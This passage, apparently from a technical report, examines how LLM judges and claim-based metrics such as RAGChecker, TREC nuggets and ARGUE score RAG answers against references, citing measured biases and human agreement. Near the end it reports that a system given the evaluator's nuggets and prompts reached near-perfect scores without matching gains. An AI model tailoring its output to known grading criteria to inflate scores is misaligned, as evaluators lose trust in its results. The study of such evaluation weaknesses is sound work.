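The first line sets a role, and a program fills the three slots in braces for each question. The last line lets a program read the mark and a person read the reasons. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on the foundations of early literacy, requires judges to justify each verdict in writing so that researchers can inspect disagreements. During development, the researchers noticed that models kept giving valid synonyms missing from the reference lists.

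Evaluators also need a rule for judge replies that contain no readable mark. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, excludes them from the results. Excluding them can bias a score if the missing verdicts fall mostly on one kind of answer. In the development data of Feng, Zhang and Chen, 79 to 89% of the answers that judges declined to grade were correct.

The grading rule, in the middle lines of the prompt, doesn't define *agrees* or *something important*. Published prompts differ on this point. In *GPBam*, the judge assesses how well an essay matches the model solution, with emphasis on correctness, completeness and legal argument. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) uses a much more generous rule, under which an answer is correct if any part of it aligns with the reference, unless it contradicts the reference or matches a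 known wrong answer. That judge agreed with two human raters on 90% and 86% of 235 responses, but the raters applied the same criteria as the judge.

The table shows what would happen to the four filter answers if a judge applied each rule literally to the 200-word reference.

| Grading rule | A: generic | B: short and right | C: detailed and right | D: one condition reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
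| Accept any agreement with the reference | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Require everything in the reference | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Reject anything beyond the reference | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Require a correct answer to the question | fail | pass | pass | fail |

Only the last rule gives the right verdicts, and it requires the judge to separate the 40 specific words from the 160 generic ones. Real judges don't apply rules this literally, but researchers have found each of the underlying errors, or something close to it, in experiments.

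### How the reference's faults reach the verdict

#### Credit for shared generalities

A judge that looks for similarity to the reference will find a lot of it in answer A. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt called RefMatch, which tells the judge to pick whichever of two outputs is more similar to the reference in meaning and style. Judges using this prompt agreed with human preferences 77.7% of the time, better than with most prompts in the study. But those references came from GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges, and were written to answer the instruction well. If four fifths of the reference is boilerplate, the same prompt favours the answer whose boilerplate is more similar to the reference's.

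No result here gives a rate for this error with templated references, but a developer can measure it easily. The constant generic answer described earlier can test a judge as well as ROUGE. The developer submits it for every question, and each time the judge passes it, the judge has given credit for generalities.

#### Penalties for missing or extra statements

In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026), two Claude models answered 50 questions from ASQA, and three judges graded the 100 full answers. When the prompt told the judges to check whether each statement in the reference appeared in the answer, they accepted only 16 to 38% of the answers as complete. Nobody had checked the answers, so some probably were incomplete. But the judges also applied a stricter standard than a reader would. One answer gave 6 December 1865 as the date the US states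 ratified the 13th Amendment. It counted as partial because the reference also covered the amendment's passage through Congress, but Zhang considered it fully supported. Zhang reached the same conclusion about eight of nine other answers that covered only half of their references. A templated reference would make this problem worse, because a concise answer omits most of the template.

Extra statements can also count against an answer. RefEval, the best prompt that Shi and colleagues tested, tells the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference and to prefer brief answers unless the instruction asks for an explanation. This makes sense when the reference is complete, but with an incomplete reference the judge would penalise answer C for including the valve numbers and the temperature limit.

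*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) examines judges that look for errors sentence by sentence. They flagged more correct sentences as wrong when given a gold reference, although the increase was statistically uncertain (p = 0.133 under one scoring method and 0.047 under a stricter one). A judge with the reference but not the source article scored 0.552, slightly lower than a judge with neither (0.565).

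Feng, Zhang and Chen measured the effect of incomplete references. Their development data included 26 answers that the dataset labeled wrong but annotators found correct after looking up the facts. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges with only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while judges that also received retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78 on average. These were short answers to trivia questions, and a long reference has more room for omissions and irrelevant additions.

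#### Replacing the reference with the judge's own knowledge

A judge may also disregard the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* (January 2026) by giving judges deliberately wrong references. They took questions from four datasets and replaced each reference, usually a name or a term. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the dataset, so a question about the best goalkeeper might get the name of someone who never played football. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplied a believable wrong answer, such as a different goalkeeper.

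The researchers then wrote two sentence-length candidates for each question, one that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the new one. Each judge graded both candidates against both references. A candidate counted as correct if it matched the reference in the prompt, whether or not that reference was true. Human annotators checked the swaps and the candidates. The table gives the accuracy of six of the 13 judges on SciQ, a set of science questions, where most judges had their largest drops.

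| Judge | Random swap: original → swapped reference (%) | Plausible swap: original → swapped reference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 → 36.2 | 92.0 → 78.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 → 35.1 | 84.7 → 69.1 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 |

Half of the candidates match the reference, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. Qwen-2.5-72B scored 35% after random swaps, so it must have accepted at least about 30% of the candidates that contradicted the reference, even if it rejected every matching one.

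Several results suggest that the judge's own knowledge causes the drop. When the researchers used the judge's wrong answer as the new reference, the drop almost disappeared. The drop was larger when the new reference was a famous person, and smaller on questions about fast-changing facts, where a model's beliefs are probably weaker.

Changing the prompt helped only partly. With GPT-4o and random swaps on SciQ, accuracy fell by 48.7 points under the standard prompt and by 34.1 points when the prompt told the judge more directly to follow the reference. Asking the judge to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points. On plausible swaps, step-by-step reasoning usually reduced the drop.

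Lee and colleagues conclude that the fault persists in larger models. This holds for the models without extended reasoning, but GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset, and the thinking version of Qwen-3-30B lost far less than the ordinary one. Newer reasoning models probably follow references more closely still. Following the reference closely removes this fault, but it can also lead a judge to mark down correct answers that the reference doesn't cover. In a later test by Feng, Zhang and Chen, judges that saw only the references still marked correct answers down, even though they ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with its reasoning switched on.

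In specialist collections, a judge's general knowledge is most likely to conflict with the reference where a local rule differs from common practice. Suppose a plant changes its coolant filters every three weeks because of unusual dust, while most manuals recommend every six months. A judge that relies on its general knowledge would reject the right answer. If the reference is out of date, the judge may be right to ignore it, but Lee and colleagues' test would count that as an error. An evaluator can check how a particular judge behaves by changing one number in each of 30 references and seeing whether the verdicts change.

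### The reference as a rival: RAG-QA Arena

*RAG-QA Arena* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of the rival design. Its references cover about 26,000 questions in seven fields, including biomedicine, finance and technology.

Most of the references were built from an older dataset in which annotators had marked short extracts, at most 16 words each, in every relevant document. For the new references, annotators saw the question, the documents and all the extracts, and combined the extracts into one coherent answer. They had to include every extract and could add other useful information from the documents. They also cited a document after each sentence, which made the answers easier to check. Language specialists audited 10% of each batch and returned the whole batch if fewer than 90% of the answers were valid. An answer failed if it included clearly irrelevant information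 or left out an extract. The biomedical references came ready-made from another dataset.

Outside biomedicine, the finished references average between 60 and 100 words. About 65% of all the references draw on two or more documents. When documents disagree, the references are meant to reconcile them. For example, the reference answer to a question about how far to trust Tor, a tool for anonymous browsing, is to use it but not rely on it alone.

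The judge compares a system's answer with the reference on helpfulness, truthfulness and completeness, putting truthfulness first. The order of the two answers is random, and the judge doesn't see the retrieved passages. Han and colleagues compared the verdicts of the judge, a version of GPT-4, with the majority vote of three people on 700 questions.

| System's answer against the reference | Judged by | System wins (%) | Reference wins (%) | Tie (%) |
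|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | People | 29.9 | 59.1 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4 | LLM judge | 32.0 | 63.1 | 4.9 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | People | 31.7 | 54.4 | 13.9 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | LLM judge | 36.9 | 59.7 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | People | 24.0 | 65.0 | 11.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | LLM judge | 24.7 | 71.3 | 4.0 |

The totals were close, but agreement on individual questions was only moderate. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.43 and 0.45. It rose to 0.71 for an easier choice, in which people and the judge compared the new references with plain lists of the old extracts. The judge is therefore more reliable for ranking systems over thousands of questions than for deciding whether one answer is good.

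The best system in 2024, GPT-4o with ten passages, beat the references on 41.3% of questions. Current models would probably win more often, and as win rates approach 100%, they stop showing which system is better.

These references were long, but the annotators built them from specific extracts and lost credit for irrelevant material, so the results don't show how well the design works with boilerplate. In principle it should work better than grading against a template, because an answer with the right interval should beat a reference that contains only safety advice. The filter reference is harder because it contains the right interval as well as 160 words of advice. If the judge counts that advice towards completeness, concise answer B may still lose. Without the manuals, the judge also can't tell whether the extra details in answer C are true.

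### Faults that judges bring with them

An LLM judge would make some errors even with a perfect reference. Lee and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges preferred answers that were longer, well formatted, free of expressions of uncertainty, or from the judge's own model family. These preferences can add to the effects of a generic reference, because boilerplate makes an answer longer, and an answer that uses *should* and *must* throughout may seem more certain than one that states its conditions.

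The size of each effect varies with the test. On open-ended questions, Xian's judges favoured long answers more than people did. When Zhang appended one sentence of empty filler to answers, 2 to 10% of the verdicts changed on ASQA and at most 2.5% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. However, one sentence of filler is a milder test than 160 words of plausible advice.

RAG-QA Arena used the same GPT-4 model as the judge and as one of the competitors, so its results can be checked for self-preference. Leaving out ties, people and the judge each preferred GPT-4's answer to the reference in 33.6% of comparisons, which gives no sign that the judge favoured its own answers over the human-written references. A reference written by the judge's own model might still give an advantage to systems that use that model.

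The judge called ties in 4 to 5% of comparisons with the references, while people called ties in 11 to 14%. This matters when two systems are nearly equal, because picking a winner turns small differences in style into wins.

Verdicts can also depend on the order in which the judge sees the answers. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had judges compare every pair among six answers to each of 650 questions, in both orders. The answers came from six models of clearly different ability in the easy set, and from a single model in the hard set. The table gives the share of pairs on which the two verdicts were inconsistent.

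| Judge | Easy set (%) | Hard set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3 | 43.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4 | 50.2 |
| People (50 questions) | 14.5 | 33.2 |

Different people judged the two orders, so the human figures include disagreements between annotators. The LLM judges' figures include random variation between runs. Zhang found that reversing the order changed at most 4% of choices, but in every pair tested, one answer was clearly worse. Order matters most when answers are close in quality, as they usually are when a developer compares two versions of the same system.

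Scoring answers one at a time doesn't avoid the problem. On the hard set, GPT-5-Chat's separate scores agreed with its own pairwise choices on only 41.5% of pairs, and no other judge did better.

The choice of judge and prompt can change results as much as the choice of system. Zhang gave four judges the same rubric and the same ASQA answers, half of them copies of the reference and half incomplete. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 85% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 81%, GPT-4.1 72% and Gemini Flash Lite 70%. Shi and colleagues tested prompts on 11 open models. Average accuracy was 73.7% with a good prompt and no reference, 74.0% with a prompt that simply included a reference, and 79.1% with RefEval, which explains how to use the reference. Most of the benefit therefore came from the instructions. Scores from different judges or prompts shouldn't be compared.

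### Which remedies work?

#### Criteria written for each question

An evaluator can list what a good answer to the question needs instead of asking whether an answer agrees with the reference. For the filter question, the criteria might be the normal interval, the shorter interval for dusty sites and the pressure limit, and Answer A meets none of them.

Feng, Wang and colleagues had judges write criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers. Inconsistent verdicts fell by 16%. The researchers infer that judges otherwise change their standards from one pair to the next. The test measured consistency, but a consistent judge can still be wrong. If a model derives the criteria from a generic reference, "mentions protective equipment" may become a requirement even when the question doesn't call for it, so someone should check the list against the question.

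#### Instructions about the limits of the reference

Evaluators can tell the judge in the prompt that the reference isn't exhaustive and that answers need not match its style. For example, the prompt could include these instructions: "The reference may include background that the question does not require, and may omit correct details. Give no credit for matching its wording, length or general advice. Do not reject a statement only because the reference lacks it."

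None of the experiments described here tested this instruction, but results with other instructions suggest that wording helps without solving the problem. RefEval's explanation of how to use a reference improved accuracy by about five points, and direct instructions removed less than a third of GPT-4o's drop on swapped science references. In another of Zhang's tests, the judge checked only the claims in the candidate. Adding an instruction to consider completeness didn't help it notice omissions, because the procedure didn't require it to look for them. An instruction probably works better if the prompt also has the judge first list the parts of the reference that answer the question.

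If the judge is told that it may accept statements missing from the reference, it needs some way to distinguish correct details from invented ones.

#### Source passages and retrieved facts

Passages from the documents can supply that check. Feng, Zhang and Chen built FactForm, a grader that accepts an answer if it matches the reference and otherwise checks it against facts retrieved from Wikipedia using only the question. They tested it on 998 new answers and had people check the facts in 400 of them. Correct answers lost 0.08 points on average, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 under three reference-only judges. Wrong answers received 0.07 points, about the same as under the most lenient of those judges.

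FactForm's first step would be risky with long references because matching a paragraph of maintenance advice, unlike matching a name or a date, is not good evidence that an answer is right. The step would be safe only if the reference were first cut to the part that answers the question.

Giving the judge passages alongside an unchanged reference may also help little. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* reports that judges given both seemed to rely mainly on the reference. A likely reason is that comparing two similar texts is easier than finding the relevant passage in an article. An evaluator who distrusts the references could therefore run the judge once with only the passages and once with only the reference, then read the answers where the two verdicts differ.

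#### Several judges

Feng, Wang and colleagues combined the verdicts of three different models. With strong models, this reduced the share of inconsistent verdicts only slightly compared with the best single judge, from 7.2% to 6.7% on the easy set and from 25.0% to 24.5% on the hard set. Weaker models gained slightly more. Debates, in which copies of one model discuss the answers before voting, often made the verdicts less consistent. With Qwen3-4B, inconsistency on the easy set rose from 12.9% to 33.4%, although a larger Qwen model improved on the hard set. Debate had also given mixed results in Fan's tests.

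Averaging verdicts from several judges reduces random errors but not errors the judges share. If three judges read the same generic reference and all penalise an answer for the same omission, their agreement is no evidence that the omission matters.

#### Swapped order

The simplest remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders, as Shi and colleagues did whenever they measured a judge's accuracy. This doubles the number of judgments. Averaging the two results cancels a consistent preference for the first or second position, and counting a reversal as a tie partly corrects for the judge calling too few ties. But swapping doesn't correct biases from length, style or the reference, since these stay the same in both orders.

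### Evidence from specialist domains

Most experiments on fixed criteria, panels of judges and swapping the order of answers used general questions. The evidence from law and science is mainly about how well judges perform, and less of it covers which remedies help.

In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an LLM judge graded GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes, and two of the researchers rated the same answers using the official answers and the relevant legal documents. The judge agreed with them on 88.3% of the answers. It rejected 15% of the answers the researchers considered correct and accepted only 3% of those they considered wrong. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the official answer but less specific. Such strictness may sometimes be right in law, because a missing condition can change the outcome.

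*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a case in which the mark depended on the weight given to one specific statement. A candidate in the Thai bar exam reached an acceptable conclusion but never named Section 1023/1, the provision that decided the legal question. One human examiner gave the essay 1 point, and the other two gave it 7 and 8. Three LLM judges gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. They also identified the omission but treated it as a modest flaw. Their close agreement could reassure a developer who hadn't seen the examiners' marks. Anyone writing a question-specific criterion would have to decide whether naming the section is essential, and the examiners themselves disagreed about that.

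The most relevant specialist work on giving judges access to sources is the scientific benchmark by D'Souza and colleagues, whose judges grade answers against paper abstracts instead of a reference. To test the judges, the researchers spoiled good answers in subtle or obvious ways, for example by adding a basketball result to an answer about nitrogen fixation in the Pacific. The judges were "unexpectedly fragile" against such changes. The researchers attribute part of the problem to a bias towards favourable ratings, and they trained a smaller model to be more critical. Removing the reference avoids its boilerplate and gaps, but a developer still has to check that the judge gives bad answers low marks.

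## Does splitting the reference into separate claims solve the problem?

Splitting the reference into separate claims does not solve the problem by itself. A judge that compares a whole answer with a whole reference has to decide how much each statement matters. Scoring each claim separately makes those weights explicit, but if every claim in a generic reference counts equally, an answer with no useful content can still score highest. The ranking changes only when someone decides which claims the question requires.

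### The method, step by step

A claim is one short statement that a reader can check by itself. "Replace the coolant filter every six months, or every three months at dusty sites" contains two. An evaluator, usually with a language model's help, works through four steps:

1. Extract the claims from the reference answer.
2. Mark the required claims, meaning those that an answer must contain to count as answering the question.
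3. Test whether the candidate answer states each claim, in whatever words. "Twice a year" passes for "every six months".
4. Count the results.

The basic scores are

$$\text{claim recall} = \frac{\text{reference claims that the candidate states}}{\text{all reference claims}}$$

$$\text{claim precision} = \frac{\text{candidate claims that the reference supports}}{\text{all candidate claims}}$$

and F1 is again their harmonic mean. Precision needs an extra round of extraction, because the evaluator has to split the candidate into claims too. If the evaluator has marked the required claims, a further score becomes possible:

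$$\text{required recall} = \frac{\text{required claims that the candidate states}}{\text{all required claims}}$$

Some widely used tools skip the second step, so they can compute only the first two scores.

### Ten claims from the filter reference

Suppose a model extracts ten claims from the 200-word filter reference. Seven are generic, such as "maintenance is essential to safe operation" and "staff should wear protective equipment". Three specify when to replace the filter: every six months, every three months at dusty sites, and immediately if the pressure drop is above 2 bar. The count leaves out the instruction to record the change on form M12, which causes a separate problem described below. The numbers for the four answers are invented.

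| Answer | Claims in the answer | Supported by the reference | Precision | Recall, all ten | F1 | Required recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: generic | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 6/10 | 0.67 | 0/3 |
| B: short and right | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 3/10 | 0.46 | 3/3 |
| C: detailed and right | 14 | 5 | 0.36 | 5/10 | 0.42 | 3/3 |
| D: one condition reversed | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 9/10 | 0.90 | 2/3 |

Recall over all ten claims ranks the answers in the same order as word overlap did, with the empty answer A ahead of both correct ones. Required recall ranks B and C above A, giving them full scores and A zero.

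Splitting helps with D. Under ROUGE, its reversed condition counted as one mismatched word in 200. It now counts as one failed claim in ten, or one in three if only required claims are scored, which gives D a score of 2/3. An answer that left out the pressure limit would get the same score, but D is more dangerous because it gives the operator a false instruction. An evaluator should therefore record contradicted claims separately from missing ones.

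Giving generic claims a lower weight is a compromise between counting them fully and ignoring them. If each specific claim has a weight of 1 and each generic claim a weight of *w*, the scores are

$$A = \frac{6w}{7w+3} \qquad B = \frac{3}{7w+3} \qquad C = \frac{2w+3}{7w+3}$$

The correct answer, B, scores higher than the empty answer, A, only if *w* is below 0.5. The two would tie under the reasonable-sounding rule of giving half marks for background.

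### RAGChecker, TREC nuggets and ARGUE

Three well-known methods score claims, but they differ in where the claims come from and in who decides which ones matter.

| | RAGChecker | TREC nuggets | ARGUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the claims | Reference answer | Relevant documents | Relevant documents |
| Who decides what is required | Nobody | A person or a model | A person |
| Correct claim that is not on the list | Lowers precision | No effect | No penalty if its citation supports it |
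| Contradicted claim | Lowers precision and recall | Same as an omission | Counts as a wrong answer |

*RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model, Llama-3-70B, to extract and test the claims. It weights every reference claim equally, so it would give A, B and C the first set of scores in the filter example.

Ru and colleagues built many of their benchmark's references from short answers that people had marked in the documents. Because RAG systems now write long answers, the researchers had GPT-4 expand the short ones, and kept an expanded answer only if the passages supported all of its claims. This check removes invented claims but keeps true ones that aren't needed to answer the question. An evaluator with a similar dataset may do better to use the original short answers, which are close to a list of the required claims.

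Claim precision also depends on the reference being complete. For the best system that Ru and colleagues tested, the reference supported 62% of the system's claims on average. Another 32% were supported by the retrieved passages but not by the reference, and about 6% were supported by neither. RAGChecker counts the 32% as noise picked up from the passages. Some of it surely was, but the valve numbers in answer C would fall into the same category. *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering* (2025), which scores its systems with RAGChecker, describes precision as a measure of correctness, but this is true only if the reference contains every correct claim.

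TREC, a long-running series of evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST, calls claims nuggets. Since 2003 its assessors have divided them into vital nuggets, which a good answer must contain, and okay nuggets, which are worth having but not essential. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated the process with GPT-4o for the 2024 track on RAG. The model reads the documents that are relevant to a question and builds up a list of at most 30 nuggets, each between one and 12 words long. It labels each nugget vital or okay, and the software keeps the 20 most important. The model then reads each system's answer and decides whether it supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The main score is strict:

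$$V_{\text{strict}} = \frac{\text{vital nuggets that the answer fully supports}}{\text{all vital nuggets}}$$

TREC takes its nuggets from documents, so it doesn't need a reference answer and can't be affected by a bad one. But documents contain generic statements too. For a question about how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, GPT-4o marked as vital the nugget that their involvement was crucial to the scale of the trade, which is closer to restating the question than answering it.

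*On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues, 2024) presents ARGUE, which is designed for evaluating long reports with citations. In ARGUE, a nugget is a question with a list of accepted answers, each tied to the documents that support it. For example, "When did Avatar retake the title of highest grossing film?" accepts 2021, March 2021 and 13 March 2021. The list includes the exact date so that a grader can tell that 12 March 2021 is wrong, even though it falls in an accepted month.

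Mayfield and colleagues criticise older nugget methods for treating a contradiction like any other text that matches no nugget. With ARGUE's questions, a grader can see whether a report gives a correct answer, a wrong answer or no answer, so the grader would mark D as wrong about the pressure limit instead of as not mentioning it. They also advise against penalising a sentence that accurately reflects its citation, even if it matches no nugget, because another assessor might have included it as a nugget. Under this rule, answer C would not be penalised for its extra detail if it cited the manual.

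### Who can decide what is required?

#### A domain expert

Someone who knows the work can usually say which statements a reader needs, but two experts will not always agree. Mayfield and colleagues accept this by treating nuggets "as opinion, not fact". Their framework relies on one assessor's view of what is essential, and they stress that the person who sets the topic should also make the later judgements.

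The TREC 2025 RAGTIME track shows how much this selection matters. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes how assessors marked useful passages in news articles, then wrote down the broad questions that a good report should answer for the person requesting it. They then chose facts that addressed those questions and turned them into nuggets. This produced an average of 16 nugget questions per request. In an earlier dry run, language models turned marked passages into nugget questions without this selection, and the average was 146. The dry run used different requests, but that is unlikely to explain a ninefold difference.

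The main drawback is the expert time required. In the 2024 track, NIST assessors needed about two and a half hours per question to write nuggets from scratch, and about one hour to edit a list drafted by GPT-4o. They were working from many web documents, whereas sorting ten claims from an existing reference should take only minutes.

#### A model that sees the question

A language model can label claims much faster than human assessors, but it tends to mark more of them as vital. Across all 301 questions in the 2024 track, GPT-4o marked 72.5% of its nuggets as vital. Where assessors had edited or written the nuggets themselves, they marked 59 to 61% as vital, while GPT-4o marked 66 to 70% of its own nuggets for the same questions. The lists differed, so part of the gap may come from the nuggets and not the labelling. With a templated reference, a model with this tendency would probably mark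 some of the boilerplate as vital.

An evaluator could make the prompt stricter by asking, for each claim, "Would an answer that leaves this out still answer the question?" Before relying on the labels, the evaluator should compare them with an expert's on a few dozen claims, including some obvious boilerplate.

#### Recurrence in other references

The definition of a generic statement suggests a test that needs no expert. For each claim *c*, the evaluator counts how many references to other questions also state it:

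$$\text{recurrence}(c) = \frac{\text{other references that state } c}{\text{all other references}}$$

In a test set of 100 maintenance questions, "staff should wear protective equipment" might appear in 80 of the other 99 references, and "replace the coolant filter every six months" in one. Weighting claims by how few other references contain them works like the inverse document frequency weights described earlier, but on whole claims. A model that tests meaning can recognise the same advice in different words, which a word count can't. Checking ten claims per question against the other 99 references takes 99,000 tests, so it makes sense to first use embeddings to find the few references that might contain each claim.

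Recurrence measures only whether a claim is generic, not whether the answer requires it. The instruction to record the change on form M12 may appear in few other references, but it doesn't answer the question of when to replace the filter. The advice about protective equipment is generic, but it is the answer if the question is what to wear while changing the filter. Recurrence is therefore best used to flag claims for a person to check, though none of the studies described here has tested it for this purpose.

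The pyramid method, an older way to score summaries, gives a claim more weight the more reference summaries contain it, on the reasonable assumption that independent writers agree on what matters. But if several annotators answer the same question from the same template, the boilerplate appears in every answer and gets the highest weight.

### Rewriting a generic reference

Once someone has chosen the required claims, the evaluator can score answers without the original paragraph. *ASTRA-QA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that works this way. Each of its 869 questions about research papers and news has a list of topics that the answer should cover, 17 on average, instead of a free-form reference. Most questions also have a second list of plausible topics that the sources don't support. A system's score rises as it covers more of the first list, and a separate score counts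 how often it includes topics from the second.

GPT-4o drafted the lists, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. To find missing topics, they took candidates from the answers to five similar questions and had the model decide whether each belonged. Accepted candidates went on the answer list and plausible rejects on the unsupported list. This step would need care in a templated collection, because the answers to similar questions are where the boilerplate appears.

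For the filter question, an evaluator could combine this second list with ARGUE's accepted answers:

| Required claim | Also accept | Count as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the filter every six months in normal conditions | Twice a year | Any other normal interval |
| Replace it every three months at dusty sites | Quarterly where there is a lot of dust | Three months at every site |
| Replace it at once if the pressure drop is above 2 bar | Over 200 kPa | Below 2 bar, or any other limit |

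The last column catches answer D. It also catches a system that hedges by listing several intervals, which would otherwise do well on recall.

Each claim has to keep its conditions. If a model splits "every three months at dusty sites" into "every three months" and "some sites are dusty", an answer that recommends three months everywhere will pass. Splitting too little is also a problem. If one claim contains two intervals, an answer that gives only one of them gets either full credit or none. A good rule is to separate two facts if an answer could be right about one and wrong about the other.

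The rewritten list should also be checked once against the documents, because a long reference can still omit something the question requires, and deleting sentences from it won't reveal what is missing.

#### When no required claims are left

Some references have no claims left after this process. For example, a reference might say only that the interval depends on operating conditions and that staff should follow the manufacturer's instructions. Required recall is then undefined because its denominator is zero. Giving every system the same score on that question, whether 0 or 1, would hide the problem.

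If a reference has no required claims but the documents contain the answer, the evaluator should write the required claims from the documents and discard the old reference. If the documents don't contain the answer, the required claim becomes a statement of that, such as "the documents do not give a replacement interval", and any system that supplies a number fails. If the question is too vague to have required claims, it needs rewriting or removing. The share of questions in each group is worth reporting, because a test set doesn't measure much if a third of its references have no required claims.

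### How closely do automatic nugget scores match human ones?

Model-based scoring is attractive because a person can't check every answer against every claim. TREC has compared it with human scoring on a large scale, mostly by computing Kendall's τ between the system rankings produced by the two methods.

In the 2024 track, assessors graded answers to 56 questions from 45 entries. For 36 questions they edited nuggets that GPT-4o had drafted, and for the other 20 they wrote their own. For all 56, they decided by hand which nuggets each answer contained. Pradeep and colleagues then compared these scores with those from a fully automatic version.

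| Human scores based on | Steps done by GPT-4o in the automatic version | τ between systems | Average τ within a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited nuggets | Nuggets and matching | 0.887 | 0.490 |
| Edited nuggets | Matching only | also high | 0.662 |
| Nuggets written from scratch | Nuggets and matching | 0.727 | 0.36–0.54 |

Without ties, a τ of 0.887 means that people and the model put about 94% of pairs of systems in the same order. Within a single question, a τ of 0.490 corresponds to only about 75% of pairs, because averaging over 36 questions cancels errors that affect individual ones. Pradeep and colleagues consider the fully automatic version inadequate for debugging individual answers. Agreement was lower with nuggets written from scratch (τ = 0.727), partly because there were fewer questions. With edited nuggets, τ was still 0.826 on a subset of 20 questions. The draft lists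 may have anchored the assessors who edited them.

When people settled the list of nuggets and the model only matched those nuggets to answers (middle row), agreement within questions rose from 0.490 to 0.662. This is the most useful result for someone with limited expert time, because an expert has to settle the list only once, however many systems the evaluator later tests.

Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, repeated the comparison with longer, many-sided questions. They again found the closest agreement on vital nuggets when only the matching was automatic, and the weakest when the whole process was. The difference in system rankings was small. τ is about 0.84 with automatic matching and 0.82 with full automation, calculated from the rounded scores of the 20 entries that people graded on 22 questions. Human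 nuggets therefore probably help mostly within individual questions, as they did in 2024.

The scores are less stable than the rankings. In 2024, GPT-4o was stricter than the human assessors. It found full support for 27% of the same edited nuggets, compared with 36% for the assessors, mostly because it chose "partial support" more often. In 2025, GPT-4.1 was more lenient than the assessors. With the same edited nuggets, the 20 entries averaged 0.34 under automatic matching and 0.25 under human matching, and every entry scored higher with the model. Scores are therefore comparable only when the matching model and prompt stay the same.

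The 2025 track also grouped nuggets under the parts of each question and counted a part as covered if an answer fully supported at least one of its nuggets. The best entry covered 70% of the parts but only 39% of the vital nuggets. This rule could again give credit for generic statements. In the track's example question about sport, an answer covers "societal impact of sports" by saying that sports foster social cohesion and community identity.

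Agreement was weaker in RAGTIME, where Llama-3-70B matched the assessors' own nuggets to the reports. At the system level, τ was 0.549 for nugget coverage and 0.622 for a combination of coverage and citation support. Human coverage scores never went above 0.23, while automatic ones reached 0.50. Coverage also required the citation to support the sentence, and the assessors judged this much more strictly than the model did. GPT-5 Mini filled in about a third of the human citation judgements after an error in distributing the work. Lawrie and colleagues found that the ranking by coverage changed little if the missing judgements were all treated as negative, and more if they were all treated as positive.

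In these tracks, people or models drew the nuggets for each question from many documents. The results are good evidence that a model can match claims to answers well enough to rank systems. They don't show that a model can separate three required claims from seven pieces of boilerplate in a templated reference, so that ability still needs a local check.

### What happens when systems know the claims?

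When the reference is a short list of required claims, a system can improve its score by targeting those claims. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a RAG system could gain from information about its own evaluation. They used 19 report requests from an earlier TREC task and scored the reports with an automatic version of ARGUE. People had written all the nuggets for these requests without help from a model.

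When Dietz and colleagues gave their system access to the evaluator's nuggets, its nugget recall rose by 44 to 59%. When it also had the evaluator's prompts, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure. Access to the prompts alone gave smaller and less consistent gains. The researchers don't regard the near-perfect scores as real achievements. When they read a pair of reports, one produced with the inside information and one without, they disagreed about which contained more relevant facts. But one of them found the citations in the informed report more trustworthy, so some of the gain may have been genuine.

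This can happen without anyone cheating. The researchers' system sometimes guessed a human nugget without seeing the list, because the guess and the nugget both covered obvious facts about the topic. The overlap is likely to be larger if the same language model drafts the required claims and writes the answers. A developer who reads the list whenever an answer fails will also adapt the system to it, perhaps without noticing.

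Dietz and colleagues recommend blind evaluation, in which developers submit a system without ever seeing the required claims. A small team can do something similar by showing developers the claims for half of the questions and leaving the rest with a colleague who runs the scoring. If scores keep rising on the open half but not on the hidden half, the system is overfitting to the claims the developers can see.

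## What does checking an answer against the source documents show, and what does it miss?

A list of required claims takes an expert time to write, and developers can overfit to it. It takes less work to ignore the reference answer and check each answer against the passages that the system retrieved. This check finds claims that the passages don't support, but it doesn't measure whether the answer contains what the user asked for, so a page of generic advice can get a perfect score.

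### Faithfulness, step by step

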